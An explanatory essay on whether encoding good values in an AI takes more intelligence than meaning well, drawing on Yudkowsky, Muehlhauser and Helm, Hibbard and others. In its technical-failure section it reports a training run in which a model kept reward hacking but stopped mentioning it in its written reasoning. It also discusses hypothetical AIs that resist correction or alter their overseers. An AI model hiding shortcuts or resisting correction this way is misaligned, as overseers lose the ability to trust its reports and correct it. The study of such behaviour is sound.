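# How much intelligence it takes to encode morality in an AI, compared with having good intentions

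## What is being compared

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make artificial intelligence act as people would want it to. A recurring claim in the field compares wanting an AI to do good with being able to give it values that make it do good. According to this claim, the wish is common and takes no effort, but few people or machines are able to give an AI such values, which takes a great deal of intelligence.

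Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in December 2008 that "Good intentions are not only common, they're cheap." The line comes from *What I Think, If Not Why*, a blog post from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky listed his positions in the post and deliberately left out the arguments. He also wrote that an English sentence like "make people happy" cannot describe the values a good AI would need, and that testing is not enough to guarantee that the AI has acquired those values.

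Encoding morality here means getting good values into a machine by any method. Programmers could write the values down, have the machine learn them from examples, or have it work them out from something outside itself, such as what people would want on reflection. These values include more than moral rules. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as systematic preferences, the criteria by which someone ranks one option above another. A few are absolute, such as the rule that parents must never sexually abuse their children, but most are relative and conflict with each other, as when the more sustainable of two products is less safe.

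### Two senses of good intentions

Good intentions can belong to the people who build an AI or to the AI. The builders' good intentions are their wish that the AI do good. The AI's intentions are what it is trying to bring about, as distinct from what it knows. Trying, in this sense, doesn't require feelings, so a chess program can be said to try to win.

Yudkowsky's remark was about the good intentions of an AI's builders. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) argued that it will hardly matter whether nice or bad people create advanced AI first "if even the nice people don't know how to make nice AIs." The nice people already have good intentions, but the AI's good intentions are a result they hope for and part of what they have to encode. So even if having good intentions takes builders as little intelligence as Yudkowsky says, we can't infer how much it takes to give them to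 a machine.

In people too, knowing what is good is separate from wanting it, so a person can have both, either one alone, or neither. Suppose a man has crushing chest pains at home.

- A good doctor who lives next door sees what is wrong, calls an ambulance and stays with him. She both knows and wants.
- A kind neighbour with no medical training tells him to lie down and makes him tea, and an hour goes by. The neighbour wants but does not know.
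- An able doctor who does not care recognises the heart attack and goes back to dinner. He knows but does not want.
- A passer-by hears groaning through the window, has no idea what it means, and walks on.

The neighbour and the second doctor leave the man equally badly off, but a first-aid course would prevent only the neighbour's failure. An AI could fail in either way. The researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and such an AI can still blunder like the neighbour. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, an AI like the second doctor is also possible.

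The chest-pain case is simpler than most because everyone agrees that the man ought to live, so the only knowledge in question is medical. In general, knowing what is good means knowing both which outcomes are good and which actions lead to them. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) separates these two kinds of knowledge with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer traffic accidents but disagree about a factual matter that a study could resolve, so a machine with the same goal and decent statistics could settle the dispute without learning any more ethics. Statistics help much less when people want different outcomes.

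### Where the intelligence is needed

A common working definition of intelligence, from the AI researcher Shane Legg, is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Three different agents might need intelligence here, so the question "How much intelligence does it take?" is incomplete unless it specifies whose.

The builders need intelligence if they are going to specify the values themselves. In MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* (current as of 2013), Luke Muehlhauser points out that "maximize human happiness" sounds simple because it contains few words, yet philosophers and scientists have failed for centuries to spell out exactly what it means. Heylighen gives the everyday example of buying something. The buyer cares about price, safety, reliability, looks, bulk, how the maker behaves, and other things, with no obvious end to the list. Even if the builders stop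 at 24 criteria, they still have to score each product on each one, including qualities like elegance that are hard to put a number on. They also have to decide how much each criterion counts, such as whether sustainability is three times as important as safety or one and a half times. Then they need a rule for combining the scores, which may not be simple addition. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), even with only one person, whose preferences are fixed and well defined, a subtle mistake in the specification can give unacceptable results if the system optimises for its literal wording.

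Builders also have moral blind spots that technical skill can't remove. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine that Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed copy of ancient Greece's moral code. Even if he had meant well and made no engineering mistakes, the mind would have gone on accepting slavery.

The intelligence can also be in the machine that learns. Muehlhauser describes a scheme in which human judges rate thousands of actions, character traits and laws for moral acceptability, and the machine finds the pattern and applies it to new cases. The judges never have to state the principle behind their ratings, but the machine has to find it and may find something else. In a parable Muehlhauser uses, researchers train a program on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of plain forest. It sorts another 50 of each perfectly but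 does badly on new pictures, because all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the program had learned to recognise the weather. A machine learning morality could make a similar mistake, since it has to separate what people value from whatever happened to accompany it in the examples.

The machine that acts may also need intelligence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare a toaster with Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. A toaster's designers foresee everything it is supposed to do, so it needs no understanding of its purpose. Deep Blue's programmers could not list a good move for every position, because there are too many positions, and moves they chose themselves would not have beaten Kasparov. Instead, they gave it a goal, to reach a winning position, and the ability to look ahead. An AI that works across many areas of life is like Deep Blue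 in this respect. Its builders have to specify something like "act so that the consequences do not harm people". However good their intentions, the machine cannot follow that instruction unless it can work out the consequences of its actions.

These demands trade off against each other. If the machine learns better, the builders can specify less, although they still have to choose what it learns from. A short instruction about outcomes moves work from the builders to the machine that acts. Researchers can measure a learning machine by its size and test scores, the content of the values in bits, and the acting machine's work in computation. They have no comparable measure for the builders, only the record of what the builders have and have not managed to do.

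### Friendly AI and value learning

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a highly capable AI that reliably acts for the good of humanity. His 2001 text defines it by outward behaviour, "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions", and leaves open what goes on inside the AI. It also requires that the builders not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such safeguards might work at first but fail once the AI improved.

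Yudkowsky also observed there that everyone who hears a story about an AI destroying humanity to solve a mathematics problem can tell that this is unfriendly. People have some internal machinery for making that judgement. He wrote that if an AI could fully understand this machinery, its design might not need compromises. That idea leads towards value learning, in which an AI infers what people value from data instead of being given a written list.

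The term "value learning" can loosely include training on human ratings, which companies routinely do with chatbots, but its stricter sense covers only a small research area. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes value learning as working out from human interactions and examples how well decisions accord with values, and says that implementations remain scarce. Chatbots trained on ratings probably don't count because, according to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), what a system learns from such ratings generally has no explicit link to particular human values or ethical principles. The system learns that people preferred one answer to another, but not which value made them prefer it.

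The comparison matters to both projects because of timing. If encoding good values takes more intelligence than building a powerful AI, then, other things being equal, the powerful AI comes first, with whatever values its builders could manage by that date. Their good intentions don't change the order. The harder problem could still be solved first if more people worked on it or started sooner. Yudkowsky adds in a 2015 essay that builders may have to get the values right on the first try with anything smarter than themselves, and that nobody could test a solution because the algorithms of the time were too weak to show most of the expected difficulties.

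Value learning requires an AI to become able to understand what people value before it becomes able to do great damage. This could happen if the learning that makes the AI powerful also teaches it about human values.

Heylighen argues that encoding human values in an AI is hard because most of them are implicit. People do not notice that they rely on these values, so they cannot write them out fully enough for a programmer. But he thinks language models make the task easier, because they absorb values along with knowledge from the text people have written. He sees the remaining problem as getting the models to apply those values intelligently.

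### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number that sets its strength. These numbers are essentially the model's parameters, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Before training, they are random and the model produces gibberish.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely, and repeats this process trillions of times. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised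 chips. The product is a base model, which is good at continuing text. Its training text includes a vast amount of writing about what people praise and blame, but nothing so far has trained it to prefer a kind continuation to a cruel one.

Fine-tuning is the later, much smaller training that shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning developers show it examples of the kind of answer they want. In reinforcement learning they let it produce answers and reward the better ones, often using human judgements of which those are. (Post-training is the wider name for everything after pretraining that refines the model in this way.)

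For a sense of scale, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Pretraining used 33 trillion tokens. The company then made separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, training each with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists.

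Pretraining takes much more computing than post-training, though the gap varies. The fairly cheap model in *EngGPT2* (2026), which cost about €500,000 to train, took roughly 235,000 hours of chip time for pretraining and about 4,000 for post-training, a ratio of nearly sixty to one. The ratio in arithmetic operations was about 150 to one, because the chips ran less efficiently during post-training. The model in *Olmo 3* (2025) took about 47 days of pretraining and nine of post-training. Part of those nine days went on repeated runs to find good settings, because the theory of post-training is less developed. Computing time also doesn't include human labour, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as only moderately demanding in computation but highly demanding in labour.

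### Description length

How much there is to encode is a separate matter from how clever anyone must be to encode it, and description length is the standard way to measure it. The description length of a string of symbols, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs it. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, write this as

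$$C(y) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : P() = y\}$$

where $y$ is the string and $P$ is a program that runs without any input.

A long string can have a short description. The Python program `print("01"*500000)` produces a million digits, 010101 and so on, but is only 18 characters long, or 144 bits at eight bits per character. By contrast, if a string records a million tosses of a fair coin, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits will produce it. Programs are strings of bits too, and there are far fewer short programs than million-digit strings of 0s and 1s. Fewer than one in a million of those strings has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

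Changing the programming language shifts every description length by up to a fixed amount, which matters little for long strings and a lot for short ones. No general procedure can compute description length, so practical estimates are upper limits. A researcher who finds a 144-bit program for a string has shown that its description length is at most 144 bits, but a shorter program might exist.

The length of a description in bits is also a poor measure of the intelligence needed to produce it. Copying out a million coin tosses takes no insight, but a physical law that fits on one line may take centuries to find. A short description of human values, if one exists, could still be very hard to find, and a machine might learn a long one without much trouble from enough examples.

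A set of values also differs from a string because it has to apply to an unlimited number of situations and can be good enough without being perfect. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deal with this by defining the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. Getting 90% of cases right may take far less information than getting all of them right, so any figure for the complexity of human values depends on how many mistakes we accept.

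## Why goodwill in the builders is not enough

Yudkowsky explained why he puts little weight on good intentions in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). The chapter describes two ways in which an attempt to build friendly AI can fail. Philosophical failure means trying to build the wrong thing, so that even complete success would benefit nobody. Technical failure means that the builders misunderstand their own code, so the AI does not work as they think it does. A project can fail in both ways even if nobody involved means harm.

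### Philosophical failure

Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is the communism of the late nineteenth century. Its first advocates were mostly idealists, and they couldn't learn from the example of Soviet Russia, which didn't exist yet. They expected communism to give labourers shorter hours, higher pay and happier lives. Yudkowsky concludes that the people behind a huge catastrophe need not be evil or unusually stupid. People who assume otherwise will see that they are neither and decide that they could never cause one.

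Suppose an idealist programs an AI to implement communism because he believes that people ought to be happier and less overworked, and that communism will make them so. The first belief is a value judgement and the second is a prediction. An intelligent machine could check the prediction against the evidence, but the programmer has given it only the conclusion, so it will keep implementing communism whatever it learns about the effects. Yudkowsky describes the mistake as programming in a means instead of an end.

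A machine can correct its builders' factual mistakes if they leave it free to do so. Yudkowsky imagines programmers before Copernicus who build an intelligent machine while believing that the Sun orbits the Earth. The machine could still discover the truth as long as its programmers understood how to draw conclusions from evidence. Similarly, the builders of a friendly AI would not need to know which political system works best.

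The idealist in this story is kind and may be clever, but cannot tell that a cherished goal is a guess about how to reach another goal. Yudkowsky adds that working out what one wants often takes deep technical understanding. The communist case is fairly easy to fix because the mistake was about facts. A machine that only checked predictions would not help builders who were wrong about their ultimate goal, as Archimedes would have been about slavery.

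### Technical failure

Yudkowsky's example of technical failure was a proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard published in 2001. Hibbard wanted intelligent machines to feel unconditional love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Builders would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that the machines' reward would be human happiness.

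Yudkowsky objected that a network that can tell smiling faces from frowning ones might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. While the AI is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing things that people like. Once it can rearrange matter on a large scale, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces instead. No test during development would show the problem, because the AI would not yet have that power.

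In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) rejected the criticism, saying that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for separating a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. He also argued that the smiley-face story requires a system that is brilliant in general but absurdly stupid at recognising humans and their emotions. In his own design, people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. That is a fair reply to the idea of a recogniser that never improves. But it still relies on the machine accepting corrections after it has become more intelligent than its teachers, and Yudkowsky's worry was that it would resist them.

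Yudkowsky argues that builders can't count on even a very intelligent AI to work out what they meant and send back faulty code, because the code is the AI rather than a set of instructions it reads. Programmers joke about an instruction called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean". Someone might manage to write it, but that would take work and could also go wrong. For example, if DWIM were defined as maximising the programmers' satisfaction with the code, a powerful AI might alter their brains until they were satisfied.

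The chapter's main evidence that such failures happen is the story of the tank classifier. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, because he could find no first-hand report. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes a version with the tanks on sunny days instead of cloudy ones.

A recent case from Google is better documented. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high training score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent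 Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the run, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track shortcuts one for one, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and not part of any production model.

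Google's engineers had a good goal, which was to reduce shortcuts, but they mistakenly penalized mentioning shortcuts instead. They noticed the mistake because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. A developer who only counted mentions of shortcuts would have thought the training was working. To avoid a technical failure, builders need to know what their training actually rewards and have a way to check the results that doesn't depend on the model they are training.

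### The golem genie

Builders could avoid some of these failures if they could write down exactly what they want. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that nobody can do this yet, and they begin with a thought experiment. An unstoppably powerful genie appears and says it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have nothing ready, the genie will adopt the first logically coherent moral theory anyone states to it.

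Muehlhauser and Helm describe a powerful AI they call the Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly what people tell it. It is dangerous because it is powerful enough to use methods nobody foresaw, and so literal that it acts only on precise specifications and ignores common sense. In Yudkowsky's example, which depends on the same two properties, someone wishes to get their mother out of a burning building, and an explosion could grant the wish.

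Muehlhauser and Helm then consider what would happen if a machine with these properties followed various moral theories.

| Instruction | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | The machine fills its surroundings with tiny minds that repeat one intensely pleasurable experience |
| Minimise human suffering | It kills everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | It rewires people so that they want only to lie on the ground |
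| Never harm a human | It meets a case where every option, including doing nothing, harms someone |

The third result is less arbitrary than it looks, because a person's desires are often inconsistent and satisfying them can thwart someone else's. It may therefore be easier for a machine whose goal is to satisfy as many desires as possible to change people's desires than to meet them.

Adding rules does not help much. If builders impose the rules from outside, a machine with other goals will look for ways around them. If they make the rules part of its goals, they have to define words like "harm" and "human". Defining harm as pain in the nervous system, for example, raises the same problem as pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm also don't trust a machine to learn principles from example cases. It could make the same mistake as the tank program, and a very intelligent machine will also create situations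 unlike any of the examples.

Muehlhauser and Helm think it is unlikely that anyone will produce a safe moral theory within the genie's fifty years, because philosophers have found repugnant consequences in one theory after another for more than two thousand years. They admit that this is not proof. They list more than a dozen theories they did not test, including rule utilitarianism and several forms of Kantian ethics, and invite readers to test them.

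The story also makes the task about as hard as it could be, because the principles have to cover every situation and be right the first time. If people could correct the genie after it made mistakes, they could start with much less complete principles. The story further assumes that the genie takes instructions literally. That fits a machine that runs on a hand-written formula, but language models learn from ordinary writing and usually take a request in its ordinary sense.

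### What people know about their own values

Muehlhauser and Helm think psychology provides stronger evidence than the thought experiment. In one study, researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces for a few seconds and asked which was more attractive. They then handed the men the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes they used sleight of hand to give them the other one. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest explained a choice they had never made. Some said they liked the woman's smile, although the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn.

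Split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain, can invent similar explanations. Experimenters showed the command "walk" to one patient's right hemisphere, and he got up and walked away. When they asked why, he said he wanted a drink from the fridge. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not received the command, so he made up a reason.

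According to Muehlhauser and Helm, people are bad at identifying the causes of their moral judgements. They cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread, a faint bad smell or a feeling of being clean affected those judgements. This is the weakest part of their evidence, because psychologists have had trouble reproducing several effects of this kind.

Muehlhauser and Helm also draw on brain research, which suggests that people assign value to an option through at least two processes. Through one, a person repeats whatever brought a reward before, even in a situation that barely resembles the earlier one. Through the other, the person pictures the results of an action and aims for the ones they want. The two processes can favour different options, so there may be no single ranking in a person's head for a programmer to copy. Muehlhauser and Helm see some hope in the second process, because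 it may be more consistent than behaviour as a whole.

These findings are a serious problem for builders who plan to introspect and write down what they find. They are less of a problem for a machine that learns from people's choices, since a choice can be informative even when the chooser gives a false reason for it. But the men in the photograph study also accepted a face they had rejected moments earlier, so choices are not perfectly reliable either.

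### Fred and the friendly AI

Someone who means well could study the problem first. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) uses an imaginary man called Fred to show how much study it might take. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls what a person would want in this sense their "volition". Fred is only one fact away from knowing his volition about the boxes, and he would agree at once if someone told him.

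Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer whose people have never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred's volition is about the code of a friendly AI. To answer, Fred would have to learn many facts and several whole disciplines, settle moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. Even a successful crash course would take years. Depending on how his education went, he might write quite different AIs, and the Fred of today might not recognise any of those later Freds as himself.

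Fred's goodwill still has some value. Even though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, he would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips. But recognising a bad outcome doesn't enable him to specify a machine that would avoid it. Most people, including most who build AI, are in the same position.

Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what Fred, and everyone else, would want if they knew more and thought faster. Fred no longer has to write the code, but someone still has to specify how the AI should do this. According to Yudkowsky, writing that as an ordinary computer program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and only a generally intelligent AI could learn to do it.

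The same essay ranks the parts of the problem by difficulty. Keeping a well-specified goal stable while an AI rewrites itself is fairly straightforward in theory. Choosing something good for the AI to do is harder. The hardest part is designing the framework for the goal so that pursuing it does not wipe out humanity, which an AI that learned to make people smile might do. So in 2004 Yudkowsky thought the technical problem was harder than the philosophical one.

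### Is specifying values harder than building a better AI?

Specifying values could be very hard and still be easier than building a powerful AI. Some people who accept the arguments above make the stronger claim that many minds able to build better AIs would be unable to state human values precisely enough for a machine to act on them.

One argument that encoding human values takes more intelligence than building better AIs imagines an alien species about as intelligent as humans. The aliens could discover how to build better AIs without knowing that humans exist, because the principles of computing are the same on every planet. But they would be bad at formalising human values, which depend on our particular evolution and history. A critic can answer that the aliens lack data more than ability, and that an AI built on Earth has libraries full of evidence about what people value.

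Yudkowsky also pointed out that people can build a powerful AI by trying designs and keeping whatever works, without understanding why it works. Faster computers make this easier, so building one takes less brilliance. But trial and error is a poor way to find the right values if the first serious error could leave no chance to correct it. Yudkowsky claimed that extra computing power does not help at all with making an AI friendly. That now looks too strong, because extra computing power helps language models absorb values from text.

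Some people argue that morality is harder to encode than intelligence because centuries of moral philosophy have produced no agreed formal theory, while engineers have built one generation of AI after another. But the philosophers wanted a theory without counterexamples, which is a stricter standard than building something that works. Machines now write good English even though nobody has an agreed formal theory of intelligence or of the English language. Ordinary people also manage to behave decently without a theory, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks ethics is one of the easier problems in AI. Those who consider morality harder reply that ordinary decency is enough for everyday life but may not be enough for someone with power over the whole world.

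Machines now do some of the work of building better AIs. Google says parts of its AI research are becoming automated, though humans remain involved. That work has produced no agreed formal statement of human value. This fits the ranking but only weakly supports it, since developers put far more effort into building better AIs than into formalising values. The case for the ranking is good if encoding morality means writing it down. If a machine can learn values as it learned English, the failure to formalise them is little evidence of how hard they are to encode.

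### Are good intentions common among builders?

*What I Think, If Not Why* says that good researchers stand out by how well they understand that a single misstep could be fatal and how well they can tell a strong assurance of safety from a weak one, rather than by their good intentions. It gives no evidence that good intentions are common.

AI developers often express concern about its risks. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They then went on building more powerful systems, and Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* asks why so many leading figures in the industry are continuing at full speed. They may not have meant what they signed. Signing a statement takes little effort, so a signature is poor evidence of what someone will do when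 safety requires sacrifices. Or they may sincerely believe that the world is safer if they build these systems before someone worse does.

Competition can keep companies from acting on their good intentions, even if those intentions don't change. Two companies might both want their AI to be safe, and each might gladly spend an extra year on proper testing if the other did too. But if neither trusts the other to wait, and each would rather lead than let its rival lead, both will skip the testing. They would need an agreement that each could check the other was keeping, because better values in either company would not solve the problem.

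Even widespread good intentions may not be enough if one careless project can do the damage. Yudkowsky's 2004 plan required the careful builders to finish everything before anyone else built an AI that could merely improve itself. If ten projects each independently have a 90% chance of being careful, the chance that all ten are careful is only about 35%.

Power can change people's intentions too. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky writes that power corrupted the communists who gained it, which the first idealists had not predicted. He uses the communists as an example of people who meant well but chose the wrong goal, and their movement's good intentions also did not last.

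People may not agree about whose intentions are good. In the comments under *What I Think, If Not Why*, Hanson told Yudkowsky that an AI that acts on what humanity would want after reflection would still serve a goal Yudkowsky had picked. He added that many people would see an attempt to put such an AI in charge of the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky replied that his aim was to be fair, and that someone who divides a pie into shares is not on the same moral level as someone who takes all of it.

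Well-meant work on friendly AI may have sped up the race. One participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* sees a strong case, at least at first sight, that Yudkowsky's talks and introductions brought powerful AI closer. But the participant doubts that MIRI's plan to build a friendly AI did much to speed things up, and would be surprised if Demis Hassabis had founded DeepMind partly to beat MIRI to it.

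## How much information human values contain

Even well-meaning builders with no rivals would have to encode good values in an AI, and the difficulty depends partly on how much information those values contain. If they fit on a page, someone might eventually write them down. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an essay about a wish that goes wrong, Yudkowsky argued that they would take much more than a page.

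### The burning building

A fire has trapped your elderly mother in a building. You use a wheelchair, so you can't go in, and nobody is close enough to hear you shout. But you have a device called an Outcome Pump, which uses a tiny time machine to reset time until a chosen outcome happens. You can also set how likely a reset is after each outcome. For example, if you toss a fair coin and set the chance of a reset at 99% after heads and 1% after tails, the odds of ending up with tails become 99 to 1.

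The Pump has no mind and doesn't understand English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software, so you show it a photograph of your mother and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The Pump also has a regret button, and it makes any future in which you press the button extremely unlikely, but a burning beam can crush you before you reach it.

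You could add a condition that the building must not explode, but then your mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. If you require her to be alive, she may be horribly burned, so you add her health. A purple monster might carry her out and leave her traumatised, so you add her state of mind. She might land unhurt on a desert island, away from everyone she knows. You also care about how the rescue affects others. You would accept the death of the family dog if it ran to fetch a firefighter, though you would rather avoid it. You wouldn't trade a stranger's life for hers, but you may be unsure about a convicted murderer who dies trying to save her.

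A human rescuer would need none of these conditions, because blowing up the building would never occur to them. The request sounds safe to us because we assume whoever hears it shares our values. Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The growing list of repairs alone does not prove that human values take many bits to describe. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program that looked far enough ahead could in principle play well from any of the game's many possible positions. Similarly, one condition, that your mother ends up alive and well, replaces a long list of forbidden accidents. Yudkowsky also points out that your brain has no stored sentence about blowing up buildings. You reject the explosion because you foresee that your mother would be dead, and you don't want that.

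What adds to the length is a condition that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Your mother could be alive without being healthy, and her health tells the Pump nothing about the dog. Yudkowsky thinks human values contain a great many independent conditions like these. The total must be finite because a brain is finite, but he warns that it need not be small. (He added in 2024 that he meant the complexity of what a machine would have to want, and was not claiming that it couldn't understand human values.)

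Heylighen goes further and says nobody can specify a complete function for scoring outcomes, because so many variables interact in an open environment that no physical computer could evaluate every result. But a short rule can cover more cases than anyone could ever check, as the rules of chess do. His argument therefore supports the claim that applying values takes a lot of computation more than the claim that describing them takes a lot of bits.

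### The complexity of value thesis

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says that an AI would need preferences containing a large amount of data to do the right thing without observing humans further. This claim goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, which says that an AI could have almost any goal. Even if that thesis is true, building a good AI might be easy if goodness took only a few lines of code.

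Arbital starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom, adventure and honour. The list could be shortened if some of these values reduced to others, for example if people wanted freedom only because it makes them happy. Arbital tests such claims by looking for another way to get the same result. A weak AI that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom to make them a little happier. A powerful one could set large numbers of brains to maximum happiness and ignore freedom. If that outcome seems bad to us, we value freedom for more than the happiness it brings.

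Even one item on the list can take a long time to explain. Arbital gives the example of someone trying to tell an AI what worthwhile happiness is. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. The person explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship a good one. Each answer adds information the AI could not have worked out from the previous answers.

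The thesis applies only to an AI that can no longer look at humans. Suppose 1,000 guests at a restaurant each choose one of 64 dishes, with no pattern to their choices. Recording the orders takes 6 bits per guest, or 6,000 bits. The instruction "Ask each guest and bring what they order" has 40 characters, which is 320 bits, and the same instruction would work for a million guests. It can be short because the waiter gets the rest of the information from the guests. It works only if the guests are still there and the waiter understands English.

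A rule for finding out what people value could likewise be far shorter than a description of their values. An AI could follow Yudkowsky's plan and work out what people would want if they knew more, or it could ask about cases it finds unclear. The complexity of value thesis doesn't rule out either approach. But people are harder to serve than restaurant guests, since they often don't know what they want and they disagree with each other. The rule would also have to stop the AI from changing people's wishes to make them easier to satisfy. According to Arbital, nobody yet knows a simple rule for deriving people's true values from observations of them.

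### The genome bound

The part of human values that people are born with has a definite upper limit. People inherit it through the genome, which is about 3.1 billion base pairs of DNA. Each pair can take one of four forms, so it carries at most 2 bits:

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6.2 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 775 \text{ megabytes}$$

The human genome holds slightly more data than a compact disc. Each person has two copies of it, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds little information.

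The real figure is probably much lower, because the genome also has to specify the liver, the immune system and the rest of the body. Nobody knows what share of the genome affects what people want. If the share were 1%, the inborn part of human values would take about 8 megabytes, somewhat more than the complete works of Shakespeare in plain text. Inborn values can be compact because they often work through crude signals. In Heylighen's example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Its genes can make bitterness unpleasant without encoding which berries are poisonous.

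The bound leaves out whatever people learn from their culture and upbringing, which could be just as large. Someone who hears or reads 20,000 words a day for twenty years takes in 146 million words. At roughly 10 bits per word, that is about 180 megabytes, not counting anything the person sees or does. Most of those words have nothing to do with values, but the ones that do differ between families and countries. A description of everyone's values would have to include those differences or summarise them fairly.

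It also leaves out the mother's body, which turns the genome into a person. DNA needs a living egg cell to read it, and the embryo then needs a womb. The egg cell is like the programming language in the definition of description length, and a computer given only the 775 megabytes would also need a description of the egg cell and the womb.

The genome bound is a good argument that inborn values are not endlessly complicated. It doesn't show that they are complicated, because their description could be far shorter than the upper limit. It also suggests that a large language model has plenty of room for them. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model would take up about 2,000 times as much space as the genome.

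### Could human values be simpler than they look?

Most people have an untaught sense of how things move, called folk physics. It is a jumble of rules of thumb, such as the idea that a moving object stops unless something keeps pushing it. Newton's laws are shorter and more accurate. Some people expect the same of ethics. They say ordinary moral opinion is also a jumble, and the correct theory may be much shorter, even if it is harder to learn.

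One reply is that physicists could run experiments to check whether Newton's laws were better than folk physics. If a short moral theory contradicts our judgement about a case, we can't run an experiment to decide which of the two to give up. Arbital similarly contrasts finding out facts with knowing what is good. Finding out facts has a simple core, which is to prefer hypotheses that are simple and match the evidence. That is why humans, whose brains evolved to find fruit trees and avoid snakes, could later discover general relativity. If what is good has no such core, an AI that handles three kinds of moral problem well may still fail at a fourth. Another reply is that simple physical laws can produce complicated things, such as brains, and human values may be more like a brain than a law.

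Arbital also argues that we should expect short theories of value to fail because most strings of symbols, like the record of coin tosses, can't be compressed. But this argument describes random strings. Much of what people write down can be compressed, and evolution didn't produce human values at random.

Even if the human brain is complicated, some of that complexity may not matter to human values. A tendency to become addicted to gambling is part of what drives a person, but they might gladly leave it out of a description of their values. If people thought hard enough, perhaps they would discard most of their motives and end up with something simple. Skeptics reply that evolution built the brain piece by piece without giving it any single clear goal, so it would be a surprising coincidence if what remained were simple. Arbital admits that nobody can settle the question without first deciding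 what makes something good.

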